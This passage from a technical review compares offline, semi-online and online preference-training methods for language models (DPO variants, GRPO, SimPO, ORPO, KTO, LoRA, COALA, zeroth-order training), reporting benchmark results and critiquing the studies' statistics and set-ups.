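The middle term widens the gap between the two responses, and the squared term limits how far it widens. The squared term pushes the policy in the same direction as a KL penalty if the responses come from the current policy. If they come from the reference model, this holds only while the policy is still close to that model. Once the policy has moved further away, the squared term can lower the probability of both responses in the pair and push the policy towards text that no pair contains.

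Their remedy, IS-DPO, multiplies the loss on each pair by a weight:

$$w = \min\left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}\times\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)},\ \epsilon\right)$$

This is importance sampling, a way to estimate an average over one distribution from samples of another. Pairs that the current policy is still likely to generate count for more. If training has halved the probability of the chosen response and cut the probability of the rejected one to a tenth of its original value, the weight is 0.05, and the pair hardly affects the policy any more. The cap $\epsilon$ prevents a few pairs from dominating. The weighting adds negligible computation because DPO already calculates all four probabilities.

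In a summarisation test with a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model and a weak $\beta$ of 0.01, several existing offline methods peaked after 30% to 40% of the data and then got worse. IS-DPO kept its quality, and its KL divergence levelled off at about 30. On Anthropic's dialogue data, with GPT-4 as judge, IS-DPO had a 74.0% win rate against the dataset's chosen responses, compared with 71.1% for DPO. On AlpacaEval 2 it gained only half a point.

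These tests compared IS-DPO only with other offline methods, so they don't show how much of the online advantage it recovers. Reweighting is also limited to the pairs in the dataset, so if none contains the answer with the invented statute, it can't teach the policy that the answer is bad.

### Refreshing the sampling model every few updates

There are options between training on one fixed dataset and drawing fresh samples at every update. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested several of them in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*. They generated responses with a separate copy of the model, which they refreshed with the policy's current weights after every $s$ updates. Training is online when $s = 1$ and offline when the copy is never refreshed. They call everything in between semi-online.

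All runs started from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. For maths problems, a program checked the final answer, and each DPO pair combined a random correct response with a random incorrect one. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on three sets of problems:

| Training | Math500 | NuminaMath | AMC23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.4 | 33.9 | 23.7 |
| Offline DPO | 53.7 | 36.4 | 28.8 |
| Semi-online DPO, $s = 100$ | 58.9 | 39.3 | 35.1 |
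| Semi-online DPO, $s = 10$ | 57.2 | 39.4 | 31.4 |
| Online DPO | 58.7 | 39.6 | 32.9 |
| GRPO | 58.1 | 38.8 | 33.6 |

The NuminaMath column is the most precise, with standard errors of about 0.5 points. On AMC23 the standard errors are about 5 points, too large to tell the trained models apart. These errors come from sampling 50 solutions per problem and don't include variation between training runs.

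Offline DPO clearly did worst of the trained models, although its pairs came from the model's own responses and the same program checked them. In the maths runs, semi-online and online DPO also updated the reference model during training, while offline DPO kept it fixed. Part of their gain may come from being able to move further from the starting model.

The open-ended runs avoid this problem, because all of them kept the reference model fixed. The policy answered 1,000 prompts from real ChatGPT conversations, and an 8-billion-parameter reward model picked the best and worst responses as a DPO pair. Lanchantin and colleagues scored the trained models with two judges:

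| Training | AlpacaEval 2, GPT-4 Turbo | Arena-Hard, GPT-4 Turbo | AlpacaEval 2, GPT-4o | Arena-Hard, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.3 | 21.3 | 32.0 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | 53.2 | 38.3 | 39.4 | 38.2 |
| Semi-online DPO, $s = 10$ | 81.6 | 59.4 | 61.1 | 43.0 |
| Semi-online DPO, $s = 5$ | 78.7 | 60.7 | 58.5 | 49.8 |
| Online DPO | 83.1 | 60.1 | 62.8 | 50.4 |
| GRPO | 75.2 | 55.0 | 59.1 | 54.3 |

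Online DPO beat offline DPO by 12 to 30 points, a far larger gap than any between DPO and PPO in the earlier chat comparisons. Neither online DPO nor GRPO consistently beat the other, which suggests that the source of the responses mattered more here than the choice of loss.

For each method, Lanchantin and colleagues used the checkpoint with the best length-adjusted reward on separate prompts, so overtraining alone doesn't explain why the offline model did worse. However, they didn't match the models for KL divergence, and the online models may have drifted further from the reference model.

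An 8-billion-parameter model that beats GPT-4 Turbo 83% of the time on AlpacaEval 2 has probably also learned what the judge likes.

The responses also grew longer during training, because the reward model favours length.

Online DPO on the chat prompts alone improved responses to open-ended prompts but lowered accuracy on Math500 from 47.4% to 35.0%. Training on chat and maths prompts together avoided the loss, with 57.3% on Math500 and slightly better chat scores than chat training alone. Lanchantin and colleagues give no such figures for offline DPO, so it's unclear whether fresh sampling makes this kind of loss worse.

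### What a longer interval saves

A longer interval reduces the chips' idle time, but not the number of responses the model has to generate. At $s = 1$, the chips that generate responses are idle during each update, and the chips that train are idle during generation.

Suppose generating a batch and updating on it take 30 seconds each, on separate chips. If the two jobs take turns, each update takes 60 seconds. With $s = 10$, the generating chips can prepare the next ten batches while the others train on the current ten, so an update takes 30 seconds on average. The model then trains on responses that are 10 to 19 updates old. This overlap, known as asynchronous generation, can at most halve the time. Generating ten batches together can save more time, because larger batches make better use of the hardware.

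Lanchantin and colleagues didn't measure how much time their longer intervals saved. An interval of $s = 100$ worked as well as $s = 1$ on the maths problems but made training too unstable on the chat prompts, where 100 updates of 32 prompts each would have gone through all 1,000 prompts about three times. A safe interval for one task may therefore be too long for another.

DPO is better suited than GRPO to training on responses from an earlier version of the model. DPO's loss doesn't require the pair of responses to come from a particular model, while GRPO's update is meant for responses from the current version. PPO corrects for slightly old responses, but Lanchantin and colleagues point out that the proof behind this correction doesn't carry over to GRPO, and they ran GRPO only with fresh samples.

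### Cheaper updates and fewer prompts

If GRPO samples four responses that earn rewards of 1, 1, 0 and 0, the group's average is 0.5, so the update favours the first two by 0.5 and disfavours the others by as much. The version of REINFORCE that did well in Nvidia's 2024 comparison subtracts the average of the other three responses instead. For $n$ responses with average reward $\bar r$, this gives

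$$r_i - \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j\neq i} r_j = \frac{n}{n-1}\,(r_i - \bar r)$$

which is the same quantity multiplied by a constant. GRPO's original version also rescales the rewards and limits the size of each update, but the basic signal is the same.

The number of responses per prompt strongly affects how much compute training needs. GRPO scored 55.7%, 58.1% and 57.6% on Math500 with 4, 8 and 12 responses, so going from 8 to 12 did not help. Online DPO can sample eight responses and update on only two of them. When a program checks the answers, this takes 40% of the operations that GRPO needs for the same eight responses, by the earlier operation count.

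If all the sampled responses to a prompt are correct, or all are wrong, GRPO has no differences to learn from and DPO can't form a pair, so the samples are wasted. In the runs that combined maths with chat, this happened with roughly half the maths problems in each batch.

Picking more informative prompts can take more time than it saves. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared random selection with a method that first picks the prompts on which the policy is least certain and then the pairs with the largest gap in DPO's implied reward, using the same number of labels for both. Across models with up to 7 billion parameters, the selective method did not consistently improve win rate, and each cycle of labelling and updating took about 20 times as long.

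Selection did help one fragile model, Gemma 2B. When it was trained for harmlessness with random selection, its scores on general benchmarks fell by an average of 9.6 points with one judge and 12.4 with another. With the selective method, they barely fell. The random runs had standard deviations of about 15 points because some of them collapsed and others were fine. Oh and colleagues tested only this one selective method, so a simple filter that skips prompts the model always gets right could still be worthwhile.

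Their experiments also show why a rising win rate isn't enough to justify online training. With a weak reward model as judge, some policies won more than 90% of comparisons against the SFT model but dropped over 10 points on general benchmarks.

### A research agent trained offline

Online training is especially slow for agents that search the web, since every sampled attempt involves many searches. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) argue in *OffSeeker* that such agents do not need online training. In a trial with an 8-billion-parameter model, 50 GRPO updates cost about $350 in search fees, and each update took 20 to 30 minutes.

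Their own agent, also with 8 billion parameters, first learned to imitate 33,000 successful searches by larger models, then trained with DPO on 21,000 pairs. It scored 26.6% on BrowseComp-ZH, a set of difficult Chinese web-search questions. WebSailor-32B, an online-trained agent four times its size, scored slightly lower, at 25.5%.

Against WebExplorer-8B, an online-trained agent of its own size, the result is a draw. OffSeeker leads on three of six benchmarks and trails on the other three, including BrowseComp-ZH, where WebExplorer scored 31.8%. These agents also learned from different data, so the scores say little about the training method alone. It's more informative to look at how much each agent gained over its own SFT version, in percentage points:

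| Agent and training after SFT | GAIA | BrowseComp-ZH | BrowseComp |
|---|---|---|---|
| OffSeeker-8B, offline DPO | +3.9 | +2.4 | +2.2 |
| WebSailor-v2-30B, online RL | +8.1 | +15.8 | +10.9 |
| DeepDive-9B, online RL | – | −0.6 | +0.7 |

Online training greatly improved one agent and barely improved another. Most of OffSeeker's ability came from imitation, and DPO added a few points. Zhou and colleagues show that a good agent doesn't require online training, but their main results don't include OffSeeker's SFT model trained further with online reinforcement learning, which would directly test whether OffSeeker loses anything by training offline.

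OffSeeker isn't a pure case of offline training either, because the pairs for DPO came from its own SFT model, a setup close to the one that worked best for Tang and colleagues. Its search cost of zero also covers only the training. At the paper's price of $1 per 1,000 searches and about 11 tool calls per question, collecting the 33,000 trajectories it imitates would cost around $370 if most of those calls were searches, about as much as the GRPO trial. But a team pays that once, and Zhou and colleagues have released the data.

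### How much periodic sampling recovers, and its price

Lanchantin and colleagues found that refreshing the sampling model every 100 updates closed about 90% of the gap between offline and online DPO on NuminaMath and all of it on Math500. On the chat tests, refreshing every five updates closed 82% to 103% of the gap. Refreshing every ten closed 93% to 97% on three of the four scores but only 39% on Arena-Hard with GPT-4o as judge. These results all come from one starting model, apparently with one training run per setting. Xu and colleagues' dialogue experiment, which used far fewer refreshes, closed a little over half of the gap between DPO and PPO.

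The extra compute needed for fresh sampling depends on what the team already has. By the earlier operation count, a team with a suitable reward model needs about 1.5 times as many operations as offline DPO on ready-made pairs if the policy writes two responses per prompt, and three times as many if it writes eight and trains on the best and worst. The difference in hours can be larger. Lanchantin and colleagues used 32 chips for training and another 8 for generation and related work, so fresh sampling added a quarter to their hardware.

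People can't realistically label samples that are refreshed this often. Ten updates with 32 pairs each need 320 comparisons, or 16 hours of work at three minutes per comparison, and a run of 1,500 updates would need 150 such rounds. The labels therefore have to come from a program or a model. For maths, a program can provide them cheaply and is rarely wrong. For chat, the team needs a reward model that stays accurate as the policy changes, and Tang and colleagues' preference models became less accurate as online training went on. Updating the reward model with a few new human comparisons may then help more than refreshing the policy's samples more often.

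## Other losses and lighter forms of training

Sampling fresh responses improves DPO but requires more resources. Other researchers have tried to further reduce the resources offline DPO needs, either with a loss that has fewer requirements or with a form of training that uses less memory. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) sorts DPO's many variants by what they alter: the data, the learning framework, the constraint that ties the policy to the reference model, or a property of the model such as the length of its answers. Four of the best-known alternatives are IPO, SimPO, ORPO and KTO.

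### What each loss changes

| Loss | Reference model | Separate SFT stage | Preference data |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | yes | yes | pairs |
| IPO | yes | yes | pairs |
| SimPO | no | yes | pairs |
| ORPO | no | no | pairs |
| KTO | yes | yes | single responses marked good or bad |

IPO (identity preference optimisation), the loss in Tang and colleagues' online and offline experiments, gives the policy a finite target for the gap between the chosen and rejected responses, but it saves no compute. At $\beta = 0.1$, IPO stops widening the gap once the ratio of the chosen response's probability to the rejected one's is about 150 times what it was under the reference model.

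SimPO (simple preference optimisation) drops the reference model and scores a response by its average log-probability per token:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SimPO}} = -\log\sigma\big(\beta\,(a_w - a_l) - \gamma\big), \qquad \text{where}\quad a = \frac{\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{|y|}$$

Here $|y|$ is the number of tokens in a response, $a_w$ and $a_l$ are the averages for the chosen and the rejected response, and $\gamma$ is a target for $\beta(a_w - a_l)$. Dividing by length matters because every extra token lowers a response's total probability. A 100-token response with a typical token probability of 0.5 has a log-probability of −69. A 200-token response with a typical probability of 0.6 has a lower total, −102, although its average per token is higher, at −0.51 against −0.69. According to Liu and colleagues, RRHF, a method from around the same time as DPO, already ranked responses by this average.

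Based on the earlier operation count, SimPO should take a quarter less time than DPO. *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, a comparison of training methods from March 2026, reports training times of 14 minutes for SimPO and 20 for DPO on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, and about 330 and 360 minutes on a 7-billion-parameter model.

ORPO (odds ratio preference optimisation) also works without a reference model, and it merges SFT and preference training into one stage:

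$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{ORPO}} = -\log p(y_w) - \lambda\log\sigma\left(\log\frac{p(y_w)}{1-p(y_w)} - \log\frac{p(y_l)}{1-p(y_l)}\right)$$

In this formula, $p$ is the typical probability per token, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the preference term. The first term trains the model to imitate the chosen response, as SFT does. The second term compares odds. For example, typical token probabilities of 0.6 and 0.5 correspond to odds of 1.5 and 1.

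KTO (Kahneman-Tversky optimisation) trains on single responses that someone has marked as good or bad, so a company can use the thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks in its chat product without showing users two answers to compare. It still needs a reference model. In the same March 2026 comparison, training a 7-billion-parameter model with KTO took about 460 minutes, 100 more than with DPO.

### SimPO's lead on chat tests

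Meng, Xia and Chen introduced SimPO in 2024. In *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* (2025), Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues count the SimPO paper among several that claimed to have found the best loss of this kind, and argue that such claims often depend on details of the set-up.

*ξ-DPO* (Fan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports AlpacaEval 2 scores for all five losses. The table gives the length-corrected win rate, with the uncorrected one in brackets. Both Llama columns use the same starting model, but a stronger reward model labelled the data for the second.

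| | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3 8B, better labels | Mistral 7B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 24.0 (23.6) | 24.0 (23.6) | 19.0 (15.4) | 48.7 (36.5) |
| DPO | 40.2 (38.1) | 51.9 (50.8) | 20.3 (17.9) | 70.4 (66.9) |
| IPO | 35.9 (34.4) | 40.6 (39.6) | 22.3 (18.6) | 62.6 (58.4) |
| KTO | 38.3 (34.1) | 41.4 (36.4) | 19.4 (20.3) | 61.7 (55.5) |
| ORPO | 31.6 (29.8) | 36.5 (33.1) | 24.0 (23.0) | 56.2 (46.7) |
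| SimPO | 43.8 (38.0) | 55.6 (49.6) | 30.2 (32.1) | 72.4 (65.0) |

SimPO leads DPO by 2.0 to 9.9 points after the length correction. Without the correction, it trails slightly on every model except Mistral. On those models, SimPO seems to produce shorter answers that the judge rates about as highly as DPO's, which is useful but different from producing better answers. On Mistral, DPO hardly improved on the starting model, so SimPO's large lead may be due more to that DPO run than to the difference between the losses.

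After the correction, KTO trails DPO in every column, by 0.9 to 10.5 points. That comparison matters little to a team that has only individually marked responses, because DPO needs pairs of responses. Without KTO, the team would have to skip preference training or pay for pairs.

### Why SimPO is hard to tune

SimPO's $\beta$ and $\gamma$ together set the target gap between the average token log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses, which is $\gamma/\beta$. With $\beta = 2$ and $\gamma = 1$, the target gap is 0.5, at which the chosen response's tokens are typically 1.65 times as probable as the rejected one's. Doubling $\beta$ without changing $\gamma$ halves the target gap.

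Fan and colleagues point out that $\beta$ also determines which pairs the policy still learns from. Leaving $\gamma$ aside, raising $\beta$ from 5 to 10 roughly doubles the gradient from a pair that the policy ranks wrongly by 0.5. For a pair that it ranks correctly by the same margin, the gradient falls by about four-fifths. Whether this helps depends on how many pairs of each kind the dataset contains, which a team rarely knows in advance.

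The best $\gamma$ also depends on the data. Fan and colleagues trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model with $\beta = 2$ on pairs whose responses were close in quality. Raising $\gamma$ from 1 to 6 cut its win rate from 49.5% to 3.2%. On pairs with clearer differences, where they used $\beta = 10$, the same change moved the win rate by only about one percentage point.

Fan and colleagues' own loss, ξ-DPO, divides the gap between the two average log-probabilities by the absolute value of their sum. Averages of −0.5 and −0.7 give $0.2/1.2$, or about 0.17. The ratio always lies between −1 and 1, and $\beta$ cancels out. The only remaining setting is the target ratio ξ, which they choose from the starting model's ratios on the training data. They take the 95th percentile if the paired responses are close in quality and the 99.9th if they aren't, so a team using ξ-DPO still has to judge which kind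 of dataset it has. ξ-DPO scored 1.9 to 3.3 points above SimPO on the length-corrected test.

Ahrabian, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *A Practical Analysis of Human Alignment with \*PO*, reported more favorable results for SimPO. They trained Microsoft's Phi-3 Medium on comparisons about helpfulness and safety, tested it on prompts from a different dataset, and scored the answers with a separate reward model. At its best settings, SimPO beat DPO on 51.1% of prompts and lost on 47.5%. They also compared weaker runs, using the lowest-scoring run in each method's top quarter, and DPO won only 44.3% of the time. Many DPO runs had failed to improve on the SFT model.

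These findings are compatible, because Ahrabian and colleagues searched only values of $\beta$ from 1.0 to 2.5 and of $\gamma$ from 0.5 to 1.6. SimPO may well be insensitive to its settings within those ranges but perform badly outside them. They also tried 24 combinations of settings for SimPO and only five values of $\beta$ for DPO, so SimPO had more chances to get a good best run by luck. The result for the weaker runs depends less on luck and more on how well each range was chosen.

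### Twenty losses on school maths

*Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (March 2026) runs every method in one framework, OXRL, with the same Qwen 2.5 Instruct models and optimiser. The preference pairs come from the model's own attempts at the 7,473 training problems in GSM8K, the school maths test. The main score is accuracy on 1,319 test problems, where a correct answer counts only if it is in the required format.

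The study also compares DPO with 19 other losses on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, using five seeds for each loss. DPO averaged 49.8%, while eleven of the others averaged higher and eight lower. ORPO had the highest average, 53.9%, but its 4.1-point lead over DPO was not statistically significant, because its p-value was 0.013 and the threshold after correcting for 19 comparisons was 0.0026. Only SimPO differed significantly from DPO, scoring 11.5 points lower.

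The paper concludes that the choice of loss changes accuracy by about one point and that developers can safely use plain DPO. The advice may be sound, but five seeds are too few to support that estimate. DPO's accuracy varied between runs with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, so another loss would need a lead of roughly 6 points to pass the corrected test. Without the correction, the 95% interval for ORPO's lead runs from about 1.3 to 6.9 points, so the advantage could be large or too small to matter.

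The results across seeds are also in doubt. A bug in the framework gave runs the same order of examples regardless of seed, and for 12 of the 20 losses the final training loss was identical in all five runs. Identical training should produce identical models, yet the paper reports different accuracies across seeds for every loss. Its later reruns with working seeds covered SFT and four of the losses (DPO, IPO, KTO and SimPO).

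ORPO's high score may come from its imitation term. Ordinary SFT on the correct solutions reached 54.4% at this size, more than any of the 20 losses. An imitation term gives a loss an advantage when good solutions are available to copy, so a high score in that setting is weak evidence of how well the loss trains a model on preferences.

### Rankings that change with model size

The other main part of the study tests eight methods across four model sizes: SFT, four preference losses, and three forms of GRPO. The GRPO forms differ in how they assign credit within a response, with SGRPO working token by token and GSPO and CISPO working with whole responses.

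| GSM8K accuracy, % | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B | 7B, any format |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 19.6 | 31.2 | 10.7 | 75.8 | – |
| SFT | 34.0 | 54.4 | 18.4 | 76.4 | 80.3 |
| DPO | 34.0 | 49.1 | 14.4 | 83.9 | 85.0 |
| IPO | 34.5 | 52.2 | – | 81.4 | 83.1 |
| KTO | 33.8 | 51.2 | 15.3 | 80.2 | 82.5 |
| SimPO | 26.1 | 38.7 | 6.9 | 85.8 | 81.0 |
| SGRPO | 32.5 | 58.0 | – | – | – |
| GSPO | 19.9 | 39.6 | – | – | – |
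| CISPO | 0.2 | 5.2 | – | – | – |

SimPO is the weakest of the preference losses up to 3 billion parameters and the best at 7 billion. Much of this change comes from how answers are scored, though the paper presents it as an effect of scale. In the last column, which gives credit for a correct answer in any format, DPO leads at 7 billion and SimPO is fourth of five. At this size, SimPO apparently improved the presentation of answers more than their correctness.

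At 3 billion parameters, the results depend even more on how answers are marked. Before training, the model scored 62.9% when correct answers in any format counted, but only 10.7% under strict marking, which accepts only the required format. SFT raised the strict score to about 18%, while the any-format score fell to 44.3%. The any-format score was 42.9% after DPO and 40.6% after SimPO. Under strict marking alone, SFT and DPO appear to have improved the model.

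At 7 billion parameters, each method also has effectively one run, because the bug made its two seeds identical. SimPO's strict lead over DPO is 2.0 points, but with 1,319 problems each score has a standard error of about 1 point, before counting variation between runs. At 1.5 billion parameters, the working seeds lowered SimPO's average by 4.8 points and DPO's by 2.1. SimPO's lead at 7 billion is therefore not a good enough reason to choose it over DPO.

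SGRPO had the highest score at 1.5 billion parameters, 8.9 points above DPO, which is consistent with Lanchantin and colleagues' experiments, where fresh samples helped on maths. It took 2.8 chip-hours, compared with 0.33 for DPO. At 0.5 billion, it used far more compute than DPO and scored slightly lower, perhaps because such a small model rarely produces a correct solution to learn from. CISPO's near-zero scores are a sign of a broken run, so they can't be used to judge how well the method works when set up properly.

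Models with 1.5 billion parameters trained with five of these methods have scores that span 19.3 points on GSM8K. The same models span 0.54 points on MATH, a set of competition problems, and 0.47 points on the average of three tests of science questions and common sense. The paper concludes that the algorithm matters only on the task that the model trained for. But training barely changed the average on the three general tests, which was 59.3% before training and between 59.0% and 59.5% after it, so almost any two methods would have tied on these tests.

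None of the scores measure helpfulness, honesty or harmlessness, which is the larger limit for someone choosing how to align a chat model. The study covers one family of models and has a single author, and no other team seems to have repeated it. Its code and outputs are public, and all the runs together took about 235 chip-hours, or roughly $700, so checking them would be fairly cheap.

### SimPO at DPO's setting

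The study's appendix lists $\beta = 0.1$ for DPO, IPO, KTO and SimPO, and $\gamma = 0.5$ for SimPO. Using the same $\beta$ doesn't treat the losses equally, because $\beta$ means something different in each. In DPO it multiplies the log-ratio of the whole response. In SimPO it multiplies the average log-probability per token, so for a 150-token response, a $\beta$ of 0.1 gives the total log-probability 1/150 of the weight it has in DPO.

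Gorbatovski and colleagues tried SimPO with $\beta$ from 0.05 to 5 or 10 and found the best values between 0.5 and 2.0, depending on the model and task. DPO's best values were between 0.003 and 0.05. They also cite the recommendation by SimPO's creators to set $\gamma/\beta$ to 0.5. The OXRL runs used a ratio of 5, which sets a target of making the chosen response's tokens typically 148 times as probable as the rejected one's.

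A target that far away removes most of the loss's ability to tell finished pairs from unfinished ones. The push on a pair is proportional to $\sigma(\gamma - \beta g)$, where $g$ is the gap between the average log-probabilities:

| | No gap yet | Gap of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| $\beta = 2$, $\gamma = 1$ | 0.73 | 0.27 |
| $\beta = 0.1$, $\gamma = 0.5$ | 0.62 | 0.60 |

With the recommended ratio, SimPO's training updates shrink once the model has separated the preferred response from the rejected one, but with the OXRL settings they stay almost as large as before. SimPO's 11.5-point deficit is therefore evidence about one unusual configuration, and its strong result at 7 billion parameters is hard to interpret for the same reason. The paper reports using each method's published defaults and argues that tuning would be unlikely to change its conclusion, but that is doubtful for SimPO.

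### The same losses after equal tuning

Gorbatovski and colleagues tuned each of eight losses separately, in most cases trying at least six values of $\beta$ and up to four learning rates. They trained Llama and Mistral models with between 3 and 8 billion parameters, and all the experiments together took 651 GPU-days. They scored the models mainly on AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard, so the study tests chat quality as judged by an LLM.

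They first tested whether ORPO can really do without a separate SFT stage. All the runs in this table used Llama 3.1 8B and UltraFeedback data:

| Training | AlpacaEval 2, length-corrected | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| ORPO in one stage | 14.8 | 8.4 |
| SFT, then ORPO with its imitation term | 13.4 | 7.7 |
| SFT, then ORPO without its imitation term | 24.1 | 15.3 |
| SFT, then DPO | 23.4 | 17.5 |

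Merging the SFT and preference stages lowered ORPO's score on AlpacaEval 2 by more than 9 points. ORPO did about as well as DPO when it had a separate SFT stage and used only the preference part of its loss. Fan and colleagues also started from models that had already learned to follow instructions, so the low ORPO scores they report may have the same cause.

Shrinking the SFT stage works better than removing it. Gorbatovski and colleagues trained SFT models on 1% to 100% of about 208,000 conversations and then applied each loss. Models that used 10% of the conversations for SFT scored at least 95% as high as models that used the full set with the same loss. A team could therefore save most of its SFT computing and still use DPO.

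The results for the eight losses split according to whether the loss compares the two responses. DPO, IPO, SimPO and ORPO are pairwise, meaning they depend only on the gap between the chosen and the rejected response. The other four are pointwise, meaning they raise the chosen response's score and lower the rejected one's independently. On Llama 3.1 8B, the pairwise losses scored between 19.0 and 21.5 on Arena-Hard and the pointwise ones between 13.5 and 17.3. If the ranking were random, the four pairwise losses would have a one in 70 chance of taking the top four places. The same separation appeared on Mistral 7B. It was unclear on a 3-billion-parameter model, and on Reddit summaries nearly all the losses won more than 90% of comparisons.

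Suppose a policy gives the chosen response a score of 3 and the rejected one a score of 1. A pairwise loss depends only on the gap between them, which is already 2, so training shifts to harder pairs. A pointwise loss keeps pushing the rejected response's score down toward below zero, even though the order is already right. Gorbatovski and colleagues suggest that this uses up some of the model's capacity, which would matter most on tasks the model can only just manage. They didn't test KTO, but it probably has the same weakness because it handles one response at a time.

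Among the pairwise methods, the best performer depended on the model and the test. ORPO did best overall on Llama 3.1 8B, while on Mistral, IPO led on AlpacaEval 2 and SimPO led on Arena-Hard. Most of these differences are within the tests' margin of error. The study includes no equivalence test, but it gives the best support so far for the claim that, with proper tuning, SimPO does about as well as offline DPO on chat tests without needing a reference model. Omitting the reference model saves few computing resources compared with what the tuning uses.

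### LoRA

LoRA keeps the same loss function but trains fewer weights. For example, a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix has 16.8 million weights. LoRA freezes it and adds the product of two thin matrices, which at rank 16 have 131,072 weights in total, or 0.8% as many. Only these added weights need gradients and optimiser memory.

For the 8-billion-parameter model in the earlier memory table, full training takes 128 GB before processing any text. With LoRA, the frozen model takes 16 GB, and 80 million added weights would take another 1.3 GB. DPO also doesn't need a second copy of the model as its reference, because switching off the added weights restores the starting model. DPO and SimPO therefore need about the same memory for their weights when used with LoRA, and SimPO's remaining advantage is that it skips the reference model's pass over the text.

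*Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* compared LoRA with full training on the 3-billion-parameter model:

| GSM8K accuracy, % | Full training | LoRA |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 18.4 | 18.0 |
| DPO | 14.4 | 16.0 |
| SimPO | 6.9 | 6.9 |

Training took 12 to 13 minutes either way, so LoRA saved memory but not time. The paper describes LoRA's effect on quality as undetectable, which is fair, but the experiment could have missed a loss or gain of several points. DPO's two full runs scored 16.5% and 12.4%, and the other entries are single runs. The scores also come from the model size at which strict scoring missed most of the correct answers because of their format. The study didn't include full training at 7 billion parameters, where a team would have more reason to use LoRA.

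### Training a small head on a frozen model

Feng and Pilanci (2026), in *Convex Optimization for Alignment and Preference Learning on a Single GPU*, go further by freezing the language model and training a small two-layer network on its internal features. Their method, COALA, uses a convex form of the training problem, in which any minimum is the best one, so the optimiser can't get stuck in a poor solution and needs less tuning.

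COALA ran on a consumer card with 24 GB of memory, while the DPO runs used a 40 GB data-centre chip. Ordinary DPO on an 8-billion-parameter model wouldn't fit on that chip, so the baseline was presumably already a lighter version. On Llama 3.1 8B, COALA's reported computing was 17.6% of DPO's. A large saving is plausible, since a frozen model needs only a forward pass, which takes 2 operations per parameter per token instead of DPO's 8. However, the paper lists about 10,000 trillion operations for DPO on a dataset with 59,000 training pairs. That can't be the total for a full pass over the data, because by the usual estimate it would cover fewer than three tokens per pair.

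Quality was measured with an LLM judge, GPT-4o, which compared each method's answers with GPT-4's. The table gives length-corrected win rates for models trained on UltraFeedback:

| | SFT | ORPO | DPO | COALA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 6.2 | 16.0 | 17.7 | 20.8 |
| Dolphin 7B | 14.9 | 22.9 | 26.4 | 31.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7.4 | 12.9 | 18.9 | 20.6 |

In a blind survey, 107 people also chose COALA's answers most often. On questions from a tutoring dataset, COALA got 39.1% of the choices and DPO 28.8%. On film-review prompts, the figures were 42.7% and 24.8%.

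COALA doesn't do quite the same job as DPO. Feng and Pilanci explain that the new network estimates which of two responses people would prefer, not the probability of a text. The network can't change what a frozen model writes without a further step, such as generating several answers and keeping the one with the highest score. That step adds computing each time someone uses the model, which is left out when only the computing used in training is compared. An ordinary small reward model used in the same way might be a fairer comparison than DPO.

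Feng and Pilanci acknowledge that a frozen model limits what their method can learn. If the model's features don't distinguish two styles of creative writing, no network on top of them can learn to prefer one. They recommend COALA for short, factual exchanges on local hardware.

### DPO without backpropagation

During the backward pass, a chip has to keep the intermediate results of the forward pass, and these grow with the length of the text. Zeroth-order training avoids this by estimating the slope of the loss from forward passes alone. It nudges all the weights $\theta$ slightly in some direction $\Delta$, then in the opposite direction, and compares the two losses:

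$$g = \frac{\mathcal{L}(\theta + \epsilon\Delta) - \mathcal{L}(\theta - \epsilon\Delta)}{2\epsilon}$$

If $g$ is positive, moving along $\Delta$ raises the loss, so the update moves the weights in the opposite direction. Choosing $\Delta$ is difficult because a model has billions of weights, and a random direction mostly changes things unrelated to the difference between a good and a bad answer.

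*Contrastive Activation-Guided Zeroth-Order Preference Optimisation for Memory-Efficient LLM Alignment* (Huang and Galatolo, 2026) takes the direction from the preference pair. In each linear layer, the method compares the model's internal activity on the chosen and rejected responses, and restricts the nudges to the few directions in which that activity differs most.

With texts of 2,048 tokens, training a 1.5-billion-parameter model this way took 11.1 GB of memory, compared with 26.9 GB for ordinary DPO. The method probably doesn't take fewer operations. Each update needs three forward passes through the policy and one through the reference model, which makes 8 operations per parameter per token, the same as DPO. The updates are also noisier, so training may need more of them. Huang and Galatolo warn that lower memory use doesn't mean faster training, and they give no training times.

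A 32-billion-parameter Qwen model judged the trained models' responses to 500 prompts from Anthropic's dialogue data. Zeroth-order training with random directions made the model worse than the SFT model it started from. The guided version beat ordinary DPO on 34.2% of prompts, lost on 33.0% and tied on the rest. Counting a tie as half a win gives it a win rate of 50.6%, with a 90% interval from about 47.6% to 53.6%. This result would pass a non-inferiority test with a margin of 5 points and narrowly fail one with a margin of 2.

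The DPO baseline was weak. It beat the SFT model on 26.6% of prompts, lost on 18.4% and tied on 55%, so the judge preferred one model's answer over the other's on fewer than half the prompts. Huang and Galatolo list the settings they tried for the zeroth-order methods but none for DPO. They also didn't test DPO with LoRA, the obvious choice for a team short of memory. Training with LoRA still stores intermediate results, so zeroth-order training may still have an advantage on very long texts. On short texts, most of the memory goes on the weights and the optimiser, which LoRA already reduces.

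## Refusals, robustness, honesty and diversity

Chat tests such as AlpacaEval 2 consist mostly of ordinary requests and score one answer per prompt. Two training methods can therefore get the same score even if one makes the model easier to misuse or makes it give nearly the same answer every time.

### Where the lost probability goes

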